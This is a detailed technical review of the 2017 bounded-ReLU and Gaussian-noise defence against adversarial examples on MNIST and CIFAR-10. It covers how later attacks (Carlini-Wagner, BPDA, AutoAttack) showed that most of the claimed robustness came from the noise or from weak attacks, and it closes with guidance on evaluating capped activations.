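Zantedeschi and colleagues presented their defence at an ACM workshop on security in November 2017. It combines bounded ReLU with Gaussian data augmentation (GDA), which adds noisy copies of the training images to the training set. Each copy keeps the original label and has independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, added to every pixel. For MNIST they made ten copies of each image with σ = 0.3, and for CIFAR-10 they used σ = 0.05.

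They proposed training with Gaussian noise as an alternative to adversarial training, which in their view strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, usually one. Random noise covers many directions and doesn't depend on any particular attack. They preferred Gaussian to uniform noise because it encourages the network to lose confidence gradually as an input moves away from a training image. To illustrate this, they trained small ReLU networks on two artificial datasets, concentric circles and interlocking half-moons. Confidence changed more smoothly with Gaussian noise than with uniform noise or three kinds of adversarial examples. These networks used unbounded ReLUs, so the results support only the noise training, not the bounded activation.

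A rough calculation shows why noise can help against an adversary. If the boundary with another class is flat and lies at an ℓ2 distance d from an image, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel carries the image across it with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 0.3, this probability is below 1% only if d is at least 2.33 × 0.3, or about 0.70. A network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of noisy copies must therefore keep flat boundaries at least that far away. For σ = 0.05, the guaranteed distance is only about 0.12. The noise itself is much longer than these distances, typically 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 on MNIST for σ = 0.3, but very little of it points towards any one boundary.

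Real boundaries aren't flat, and networks trained with noise don't always learn to handle it on new images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on ImageNet with random noise in place of adversarial examples, and it didn't help. Against FGSM at size 16, accuracy was 31.8% with Gaussian noise in training and 36.7% without. Their noise was much weaker, though, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1.

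### Networks, attacks and measures

Zantedeschi and colleagues used two small architectures on MNIST, a plain convolutional network (CNN) with three convolutional layers and a residual network (ResNet) with four. In the ResNet, a shortcut carries the output of an early layer to a later one, skipping the layers in between. They trained each network with ordinary ReLUs and with bounded ones. They used only the CNN for the comparison with other defences.

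Their attacks included FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They also used Random + FGSM, which first adds a little Gaussian noise and then takes an FGSM step with the rest of the budget, and the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few influential pixels at a time. The rival defences were:

- feature squeezing, which reduces the number of grey levels or colours in the input
- label smoothing, which trains the network towards 90% confidence in the true class instead of 100%
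- adversarial training with FGSM examples
- virtual adversarial training, which penalises changes in the network's output around each training image.

They argued that accuracy under attack isn't enough to judge a defence, since an attack that needs a conspicuous change to the input has arguably failed. They therefore reported three more measures.

The first, which they called empirical robustness, is the average size of the smallest successful change relative to the size of the image:

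ρ = average of ‖Δx‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

If an image has an ℓ2 length of 10 and the attack needs a change of length 2, the image contributes 0.2. To find this change, Δx, they increased the FGSM perturbation in small steps until the prediction changed. The result is an upper limit on the relative minimum distortion, and a loose one if FGSM is a poor attack on that network.

The second measure is the average Euclidean distance from an adversarial image to the nearest training image. A larger distance means the attack had to leave the region of normal data, which might also make it easier to detect. This measure overlaps with the first because large distances require large perturbations. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length 2 can change an image's distance to the training set by at most 2.

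The third is the mean loss gradient, which they called local loss sensitivity. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the description of an IBM software library that all three proposers helped to write, define it as

LS = (1/n) Σ ‖∇ₓ L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

where L is the loss on image xᵢ with label yᵢ and n is the number of images. A smaller value means that the loss is flatter around the data. No attack enters into this measure, but it depends on the network's confidence as well as its slope. In a two-class network with margin g, the gradient's length is (1 − p) × ‖∇g‖, where p is the probability of the true class. A network with a margin of 10 and a slope of 100 has a loss gradient of about 0.005, while one with a margin of 2 and a slope of 1 has about 0.12. If the slopes stay constant, the boundary is 0.1 away in the first network and 2 away in the second,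 so the network with the smaller loss gradient is much easier to fool.

### The ceiling without noise

The cleanest test of the ceiling compares networks that differ only in their activation and are trained without noisy images. Zantedeschi and colleagues ran this test on both MNIST architectures, using FGSM with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. Each column of the table gives the network used to make the adversarial examples, and each row gives the network tested on them. The diagonal entries are white-box results, and the others are transfer results.

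| Network tested | Made on CNN, ReLU | Made on CNN, bounded | Made on ResNet, ReLU | Made on ResNet, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ReLU | 73.88% | 94.00% | 94.46% | 94.21% |
| CNN, bounded | 90.16% | 87.74% | 93.65% | 93.91% |
| ResNet, ReLU | 89.49% | 90.73% | 61.88% | 78.70% |
| ResNet, bounded | 88.26% | 90.02% | 75.94% | 58.51% |

Under white-box attack, bounding the ReLU raised the CNN's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%.

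Zantedeschi and colleagues designed this comparison to choose between two explanations of adversarial examples. Either small errors accumulate from layer to layer and activate the wrong units, or the attack switches off units that the correct class needs. Under the second explanation, they expected a ResNet to be more robust, because its shortcut preserves earlier signals, and a ceiling to make networks less robust. The ResNet wasn't more robust, which they took as evidence for accumulation. But the ceiling did make the ResNet less robust, as they had predicted under the second explanation. Neither result is strong evidence for either explanation, since the two architectures also differ in their layers and filter sizes.

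After this comparison, they ran the remaining experiments only on the CNN and gave the ResNet's results as their reason. All their later measurements of the bounded ReLU therefore come from the architecture in which it had helped.

The CNN's gain shrinks or disappears when the examples are made on other models. Against examples made on either ResNet, the bounded CNN did slightly worse than the plain one (93.65% versus 94.46%, and 93.91% versus 94.21%). Examples made on the bounded CNN were a little less effective against both ResNets than examples made on the plain CNN. These results would be expected if the ceiling made the CNN's gradients less useful to the attacker. A saturated unit contributes nothing to the gradient, so a one-step attack can't account for that unit's effect once the perturbation brings it below its ceiling.

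The pattern doesn't prove gradient masking. Each network was most vulnerable to examples made on itself, whereas severe masking often makes examples made on other networks more effective. An attack that recomputes the gradient after every step would have been a better test. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* suggests measuring accuracy on images with random Gaussian noise, which takes less computation. Several earlier defences that had only made gradients vanish showed no improvement on such images.

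### The ceiling added to noisy training

The informative comparison for the full defence is between ordinary and bounded ReLUs, both with noisy training. The table gives the results for the MNIST CNN. The first three columns of figures come from the white-box attack with a growing FGSM perturbation.

| Network | Accuracy | Relative perturbation | Distance to training set | Mean loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
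| No defence | 52.07% | 0.202 | 3.90 | 0.0609 |
| Noise, ReLU | 73.96% | 0.440 | 10.36 | 0.0244 |
| Noise, bounded ReLU | 69.56% | 0.471 | 9.31 | 0.0753 |

Noise alone improved all four figures considerably, more than doubling the relative perturbation and cutting the mean loss gradient by 60%. Adding the bounded ReLU improved the relative perturbation further but worsened the other three figures. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points, the distance to the training set fell by about a tenth, and the mean loss gradient tripled. In their conclusion, Zantedeschi and colleagues describe the combined defence as producing a "smoother, more stable model", but its mean loss gradient, their own measure of smoothness, was higher than that of the undefended network.

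That doesn't necessarily mean the ceiling made the network easier to fool. It may only have shrunk the margins, which raises the loss gradient even if the slope stays the same.

The one improvement, from 0.440 to 0.471, is also hard to interpret. An attack that continued until every prediction changed would leave an accuracy of zero, so the accuracies of 69.56% and 73.96% must mostly come from images on which the attack reached its limit without changing the prediction. According to Nicolae and colleagues, the IBM library excludes these failed attacks when it averages the perturbations. If Zantedeschi and colleagues did the same in 2017, the 0.471 is an average over about 30% of the test images and the 0.440 over about 26%.

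An average taken only over successful attacks can rise when a network becomes less robust. Suppose an attack succeeds on two images, with relative perturbations of 0.2 and 0.4, and fails on a third. The average is 0.3. If the attack on a second network has the same results except that it also succeeds on the third image, at 0.9, the average rises to 0.5, which counts as a better score. The attack likewise succeeded on more images against the bounded network, which had the larger average. The measured gain may therefore reflect a different set of images rather than greater resistance on the same ones.

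Fully separating the effects of the ceiling and the noisy training would also require these measures for a CNN with a ceiling and no noise. The ceiling might help by itself in a way that noisy training makes redundant. The fixed-size FGSM results suggest this, since the ceiling helped the CNN there, but they come from a different test.

### Transfer tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Zantedeschi and colleagues also tested the defences against adversarial examples made on another network. For MNIST, they made the examples on the undefended ResNet and applied them to the CNN. The slides of their conference talk, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017), give the MNIST accuracies for five attacks, and the paper gives the corresponding CIFAR-10 figures. All the networks in this table had noisy training.

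| Transferred attack | MNIST, ReLU | MNIST, bounded | CIFAR-10, ReLU | CIFAR-10, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98.47% | 98.08% | 59.96% | 55.65% |
| Random + FGSM | 80.25% | 75.50% | 71.93% | 69.43% |
| DeepFool | 97.84% | 98.00% | 76.80% | 74.97% |
| JSMA | 98.96% | 98.88% | 76.45% | 74.73% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.87% | 98.03% | 76.61% | 74.78% |

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ReLU did better than the bounded ReLU against all five attacks, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. On MNIST, it did better against three of the five, and its largest lead was 4.75 points, against Random + FGSM. The bounded ReLU did better against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, by 0.16 points each, or 16 images in 10,000.

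The noise itself clearly helped in the MNIST tests. The undefended CNN scored 94.46% against FGSM but only 40.70% against Random + FGSM. Feature squeezing did even better against Random + FGSM, scoring 91.09%. But on CIFAR-10, the undefended CNN did better than both noise-trained networks against DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner.

Those three attacks are weak tests when transferred. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make the change as small as possible, and a change that barely crosses the source network's decision boundary often fails to cross another network's. Even the undefended MNIST network classified at least 92.95% of these images correctly. On CIFAR-10, each noise-trained network's accuracy varied by no more than 0.4 percentage points across the three attacks, which suggests that the figures mostly reflect accuracy on unmodified images.

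Kurakin and colleagues had already seen a related effect on ImageNet. Their iterative least-likely-class attack fooled its source network more than 99% of the time, but only 13% of the successful examples also fooled a second Inception v3 trained from different starting weights. For FGSM, the share was 56%. They suggested that iterative attacks fit the source network's particular weights too closely. A network can therefore classify most transferred examples correctly and still almost always fail under white-box attack.

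### Cost, generality and the missing white-box attacks

Zantedeschi and colleagues had good practical reasons to look for a defence of this kind. Adversarial training requires repeated attacks on the network, and feature squeezing requires extra processing for every prediction. Drawing random numbers takes much less computation than making adversarial examples, and the ceiling on activations adds almost none. Ten noisy copies per image make each pass through the MNIST training set eleven times as long, however, so the claim of almost no overhead applies more to producing the data than to training on it. They also made their white-box examples on the defended networks, which some evaluations of the time did not, and reported extra measures that let readers notice problems accuracy alone would hide.

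Neither the noise nor the ceiling uses a particular attack, so the defence is general in design, but the white-box evidence that it works against many attacks is narrow. All the white-box figures come from FGSM, Random + FGSM or the version of FGSM with a growing perturbation. In the IBM library, this last version repeats the standard one-step attack at increasing strengths, so it searches essentially one direction per image. It could therefore miss a much smaller change in another direction that would fool the network.

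In the result tables, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner appear only as transfer attacks, although the slides describe Carlini-Wagner as the "strongest to date". The slides include pictures of the smallest changes that FGSM, DeepFool and JSMA needed with and without the defence, and state that the defence makes these changes visible. They don't give the sizes of the changes, and they show the noise and the ceiling only together. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, soon ran their own attack directly on rebuilt versions of the networks, including one with the ceiling alone.

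## What stronger attacks found

Carlini and Wagner published their test in November 2017, the same month Zantedeschi and colleagues presented the defence. They couldn't obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the networks from the paper's description, with the same ceiling and noise levels. For each dataset they compared four networks: one with no defence, one with the ceiling, one with noisy training, and one with both. Comparing these networks shows the ceiling's effect both with and without noisy training.

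### The unmodified attack

They ran their own ℓ2 attack without adapting it to the defence in any way. For a chosen target class, the loss in that attack is

loss = max(highest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, 0)

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, choosing each target class at random from the incorrect classes. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distortion and its change from the undefended network.

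| Network | MNIST | Change | CIFAR-10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | | 0.56 | |
| Ceiling | 2.14 | +5% | 0.58 | +4% |
| Noise | 2.66 | +30% | 0.66 | +18% |
| Noise and ceiling | 2.58 | +26% | 0.67 | +20% |

Almost all of the defence's benefit came from the noise. Without noise, bounding the ReLU raised the mean distortion by about 5% on MNIST and 4% on CIFAR-10. When added to noise, it lowered the mean by 3% on MNIST and raised it by 2% on CIFAR-10. The 2% is uncertain because it is calculated from rounded means of 0.66 and 0.67, so the true difference could be anywhere from zero to 3%. Carlini and Wagner report a 30% gain from the full defence on MNIST, but their table shows that this is the gain from noise alone.

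The attack succeeded on all 1,000 images for every network. This alone doesn't count against the defence, because the attack had no size limit and a large enough change fools any classifier. For attacks without a size limit, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) advise reporting distortion rather than success rate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Complete success does make the mean distortions easier to compare, because no failed attacks are left out of them. The original FGSM averages probably did leave out failed attacks.

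Most of the defence's apparent advantage disappeared under a stronger attack. The full defence raised the relative perturbation on MNIST by 133% under the growing FGSM attack, but it raised the mean distortion by only 26% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different networks and only one attack was targeted.

Zantedeschi and colleagues had also claimed that the defence forces attackers to make visible changes. Carlini and Wagner found the changes no easier to see than those that fool an undefended network. If pixel values span a range of 1, a distortion of 0.67 on CIFAR-10 is a root-mean-square change of 0.012 per colour value, or about 3 of the usual 255 steps, compared with about 2.6 for the undefended network.

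### How far the result reaches

Every distortion in the table is an upper limit on the smallest change that would have produced the chosen class. Upper limits are enough to refute a claim of high robustness, but not to measure a difference of a few percent between two networks. Bounding the activations could have had no effect, or a slightly larger one than the table suggests.

The improvement could also come from differences in training. Carlini and Wagner reported mean distortions without any measure of spread, and they gave no results for repeated training runs. In the same paper, they tested two defences that clean up images before classification. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks in those tests had mean distortions of 0.30 and 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the undefended network here. These differences presumably come from architecture and training, and they are up to 13 times as large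 as the 0.02 that the ceiling added. The 0.02 increase is therefore weak evidence that the ceiling had any effect.

The rebuilt networks may also differ from the originals. Zantedeschi and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each training image, whereas Carlini and Wagner drew fresh noise for each one. They also didn't report accuracy on clean images, which would have helped to show how closely the rebuilt networks match the originals. They used one attack and one norm, so their table doesn't directly measure robustness to ℓ∞ changes, the kind that FGSM makes.

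These gaps are real, but they don't support the original claim. Supporting it would require a network on which the ceiling raises the minimum distortion by much more than 5% under an attack at least as strong as this one.

### How one step can miss a nearby boundary

A small network shows how FGSM can credit a ceiling with robustness that isn't there. It has two inputs, two hidden units with a ceiling of 1, and a margin g:

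h₁ = clip(10x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.9, 0, 1)
h₂ = clip(x₂, 0, 1)
g = 2h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

At the input (0.50, 0.50), the first unit receives 1.1 and is saturated, and the margin g is 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. Because x₁ acts only through the saturated unit, a tiny change to it has no effect, and the gradient of g is (0, 1). FGSM therefore lowers only x₂. With a budget of 0.10 it reaches (0.50, 0.40), where g is still 0.3. It needs a budget of 0.133 to bring g to zero.

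Lowering both inputs works with a much smaller change. The first unit leaves saturation once its input has fallen by 0.1, and the margin reaches zero when each input has fallen by 0.041, which is the minimum ℓ∞ distortion.

Without the ceiling, the first unit outputs 1.1 and the gradient is (20, 9). FGSM then lowers both inputs and reaches the boundary at 0.041. The ceiling leaves the minimum distortion unchanged but more than triples FGSM's estimate of it.

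An iterative attack works on this network. With a budget of 0.05 and steps of 0.03, its first step also lowers only x₂, to 0.47. The first unit's input is then 0.98, below the ceiling, so the next gradient includes x₁. The third step reaches (0.45, 0.45), where g is −0.25.

If we remove h₂ and let g = 2h₁ − 1, the margin at the original input is again 1 and the minimum distortion is 0.043, but the gradient is zero for both inputs. FGSM therefore makes no change at any budget, and an iterative attack that starts at the original input never moves. Someone who counted only successful attacks would conclude that no adversarial example exists.

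### A weak attack or masked gradients?

The evaluations of these two networks have different faults. The attack on the first network is too weak, which more steps fix. The second network masks its gradients, so more steps of the same kind don't help. The boundary between these faults isn't sharp, and Gomes (2022) argues in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* for treating gradient masking as a matter of degree.

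Gomes's measurements on CIFAR-10 include clear cases of each. The table shows accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The SPSA attack estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of four attacks. Feature Scatter is a published defence based on adversarial training.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
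| On FGSM examples (16/255) | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples (8/255) | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The ordinary network has no defence, yet it classifies 43% of the images correctly under FGSM and none under PGD. A weak attack can therefore make a network seem much more robust than it is, even when nothing in the network's design interferes with the attack. The network trained on FGSM examples does show masking. It classifies FGSM-attacked images more accurately than clean ones, but PGD still defeats it completely.

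The evidence favours a weak attack over vanished gradients as the explanation for the bounded-ReLU defence's measured robustness. The unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients, and it succeeded on every image, which it could not have done if the gradients had been zero in every pixel. In the original experiments, the network with noise and a ceiling also had a larger mean loss gradient than the undefended one, so its gradients hadn't vanished on average. The growing FGSM attack left 52% of the images correctly classified even on the undefended network, which suggests that it was weak with or without a ceiling.

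Some masking may still have contributed. Unlike FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack takes many steps and works on logits instead of the training loss, and its success doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

### When saturation hides the gradient

A defence from earlier in 2017 shows severe masking through saturation. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to keep their units saturated so that small input changes would have little effect. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), their training penalty measures how far each unit's input is from the nearest point where the activation has zero slope. For a bounded ReLU, this would be the distance to 0 or t, whichever is closer, with no penalty for inputs outside that range.

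In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained three-layer networks with this penalty and attacked them with both ordinary FGSM and a version that used a more stable estimate of the gradient.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Ordinary FGSM | Stabilised FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | |
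| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The saturated networks look almost immune when tested with ordinary FGSM, but this attack needs a nonzero gradient to change an image. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. Every entry was zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM returned those images unchanged.

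To attack the sigmoid network, Brendel and Bethge made the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient, which restored the gradient and hardly changed the sigmoids' outputs. They then used this gradient to build the adversarial example and gave it to the original network. In the ReLU network, the softmax had saturated, so they scaled down the activations of the final layer instead.

Like Carlini and Wagner, they worked without the original code and cautioned that their attack might not succeed on the original networks. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical artefact. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, cited their result in arguing that the same rounding can inflate CLEVER scores.

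A saturated sigmoid still has a tiny slope that the computer rounds to zero, so higher numerical precision can recover the gradient. This doesn't work for a bounded ReLU, because its slope above the ceiling is exactly zero. The attacker has to bring the unit below its ceiling or use a substitute for its slope.

### Repairing the gradient

An evaluation of a capped network should first check how often the gradient vanishes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes an automatic test that flags any image whose input gradient is zero. Recording the share of saturated units in each layer would also help, because a nonzero gradient can still omit the most useful direction, as in the first small network.

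A vanishing gradient may come from the loss rather than the activation's ceiling. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the softmax probabilities. When the true class leads by 20 logits, its probability differs from 1 by about two billionths, and single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD much more effective.

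A loss based on logits avoids the softmax. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses the difference between two logits, but its size still depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(true-class logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

With the true class first, logits of 30, 10 and 5 give a loss of −20/25 = −0.8. Logits of 3, 1 and 0.5 give the same value, because the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. If a capped network does much worse against an attack using such a loss than against one using cross-entropy, its apparent robustness came partly from the softmax.

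Neither loss restores the slope of a saturated hidden unit. To restore it, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this method for layers without a useful derivative. The attacker computes the output with the real network, but substitutes a similar function with a usable slope when computing the gradient. The method also works on networks that are already differentiable.

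Athalye and colleagues used a bounded ReLU to attack a defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps in steps, so it has no useful derivative. The attack therefore replaced each step with the ramp min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1) in the backward pass, where k is the level and l is the number of levels. For a model without adversarial training, it reduced accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 to 0%, compared with 50% in the defence's own evaluation.

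For a capped network, the natural substitute is the ordinary ReLU's slope, which is 1 for every positive input. In the small network with the zero gradient, this changes the gradient from (0, 0) to (20, 8), and one step of 0.05 flips the class. But if a unit is so far above its ceiling that no permitted change can bring it below, the substitute slope makes the attack use part of that change on the unit without effect. It therefore makes sense to run the attack with both the true and the substitute slope and keep the better result for each image.

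### Steps and restarts

Iterative attacks also fail when they stop too soon. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on the defence. Pintor and colleagues point to two defences whose published evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often, which would show that the original run had not converged.

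Running PGD for many steps does not guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss tends to plateau after a few steps, at a level that depends on the step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget and halves it whenever progress slows, restarting from the best point found so far.

Random starts help an attack leave a flat region. In the small network with the zero gradient and a budget of 0.05, a uniformly random start leaves saturation with probability 40%, so at least one of five starts succeeds about 92% of the time. Random starts are much less likely to succeed on images. For a first-layer unit that receives all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit through weights of equal size, a random start typically moves the unit's input by only about 2% as much as the worst-case change within the same budget, because the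 effects of most pixels cancel. Restarts will bring units just above the ceiling out of saturation, but they can easily miss units that a deliberate change would bring down.

### Attacks without gradients, and larger budgets

Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs, so they directly test whether other attacks fail because of the gradients. They normally do worse than white-box gradient attacks because they have less information, and Carlini and colleagues regard the opposite result as strong evidence of gradient masking. They suggest comparing the two attacks image by image, because an average can hide a few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

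In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked a defence that consisted of an activation function. It kept the k largest values in each layer and set the others to zero, so that tiny input changes made the output jump. The proposers had reported 13.1% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for the defence alone and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image before each step, which reduced accuracy to 0% for the defence alone and 0.16% with adversarial training. The activation had made adversarial training less effective than it is with ordinary ReLUs. The same averaging could help attack bounded ReLUs, because some saturated units drop below their ceilings at nearby points.

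Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed on less than half of the images, so they can't refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy. They become much stronger when the source, the network the examples are made on, is nearly identical to the target. For a capped network, an obvious source is the same network with the same weights and the ceilings removed. In the first small network, the FGSM example made on the uncapped copy at a budget of 0.042 also fools the capped version, while FGSM run directly on the capped version couldn't fool it below 0.133.

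Raising the budget is an even simpler test. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, so any higher accuracy means the attack has failed. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting success against budget until the attack succeeds on every image. For a capped network, a curve that levels off before that point would suggest the attack is stuck on a flat region.

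A defence can pass this test and still lose accuracy to a stronger attack. In Gomes's measurements, PGD without a size limit reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy to 0%, and SPSA did not do meaningfully better than PGD, but AutoAttack cut accuracy at 8/255 from 67.5% to 39.0%. The one warning sign had been that doubling the PGD budget lowered accuracy by only six points.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

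Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning by the evaluator. It combines Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, a white-box attack called FAB that searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. They applied it to more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models.

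Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Its four attacks are less diverse than they appear when a network has many saturated units. Three of them depend on the network's true gradient, so saturation can weaken all three at once and leave only Square Attack as an independent check.

That is a reason to add an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. An attacker facing bounded ReLUs could find the saturated units that support the correct class and whose inputs are close enough to the ceiling to be pushed below it within the perturbation budget, then add a loss term that lowers those inputs. BPDA and the uncapped copy are simpler options. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that targets the whole defence and making it more complex only if it fails.

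"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) warns that an adaptive evaluation doesn't guarantee that a defence is robust. It reports attacks that defeated 13 published defences, nearly all of which their proposers had tested with adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all 13, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

An evaluation should report the worst case for each image across all the attacks it uses. If one attack fools the model on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy when reported alone, but an attacker who can choose between them reduces accuracy to zero. Carlini and colleagues also ask for tests of a combined defence with each component removed. For the bounded ReLU, this comparison showed that the ceiling added little to the protection the noise already gave.

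### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested the reliability of attack software in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, comparing 102 attacks on nine networks with the same number of queries for each. They scored each attack by how closely it matched the best result of all attacks combined, across a range of perturbation budgets. The same attack, Auto-PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The weaker version came from ART, the IBM library that the bounded ReLU's proposers helped to write. An attack's name is therefore not enough to establish its strength, though this doesn't show that the proposers' 2017 figures were wrong, since they didn't use Auto-PGD.

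Pintor and colleagues had earlier found a related error in the PGD code of four widely used libraries, including ART. The code returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the network. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing for such errors by planting adversarial examples in a defended model and checking whether the attack finds them. This test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers.

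Vanishing gradients still occur, even in models that weren't designed to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data whose confidence became so extreme that rounding reduced their gradients to zero. A modified DLR loss solved the problem. According to the review *Auto-ART* (2026), even TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

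Gradient statistics also cannot replace attacks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded how loss and gradient direction changed during 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with clearly different robust accuracy looked much alike on both measures. The study is small and by a single independent researcher, but it gives another reason not to rank capped and uncapped networks by a loss gradient alone.

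This work sets a fairly definite standard for evaluating a new capped activation. Its proposers should state the norm and the perturbation budgets, train matched networks with and without the cap, and publish code and weights. They should run AutoAttack from a verified implementation, add an attack aimed at the cap, report accuracy over a range of budgets, and check that each attack has converged. Public leaderboards help with comparisons, but they have excluded defences that are hard to evaluate, such as those with random or non-differentiable components (*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, 2025). A bounded ReLU is deterministic and has a derivative everywhere except at its two corners, so researchers can run the standard tests on a capped network without special treatment.

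## Later capped activations and how they were tested

After Carlini and Wagner's test, in which a ceiling added 4% or 5%, researchers reported far larger gains from new capped activations. One design lowers the ceiling to 0.01, another learns a ceiling for each unit, and a third falls back to zero instead of staying flat. These gains are hard to trust because the attacks used to measure them show signs of having stalled. Meanwhile, work on adversarial training found sizeable effects from a different feature of the activation, how it bends near zero.

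### A ceiling of 0.01

Sooksatra and colleagues took their idea from ReLU6, and their capped ReLU is the same function as the bounded ReLU. For their main comparison, they trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers and capped only the second, which had worked best in earlier trials. They then gave some of the networks ten more epochs (passes through the training data) of adversarial training.

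FGSM and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.1, and PGD took ten steps of 0.01. The Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack had no limit on perturbation size and ran for up to 10,000 steps. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

| Adversarial training | Ceiling | Clean | PGD | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 98.49% | 9.47% | 41.77% | 0.00% |
| None | 1 | 98.46% | 7.45% | 41.24% | 0.00% |
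| None | 0.1 | 98.06% | 39.79% | 68.04% | 5.56% |
| None | 0.01 | 97.88% | 89.61% | 92.37% | 8.07% |
| PGD | None | 98.67% | 86.74% | 91.85% | 0.10% |
| PGD | 1 | 98.49% | 87.09% | 93.32% | 0.11% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 98.09% | 92.85% | 92.64% | 3.62% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 96.55% | 95.43% | 89.21% | 8.00% |

Within each half of the table, the networks differ only in their ceilings, so the comparison isolates the ceiling's effect. A ceiling of 1, the value Zantedeschi and colleagues had used, made little difference. A ceiling of 0.01 raised accuracy under PGD from 9.47% to 89.61% without adversarial training, and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

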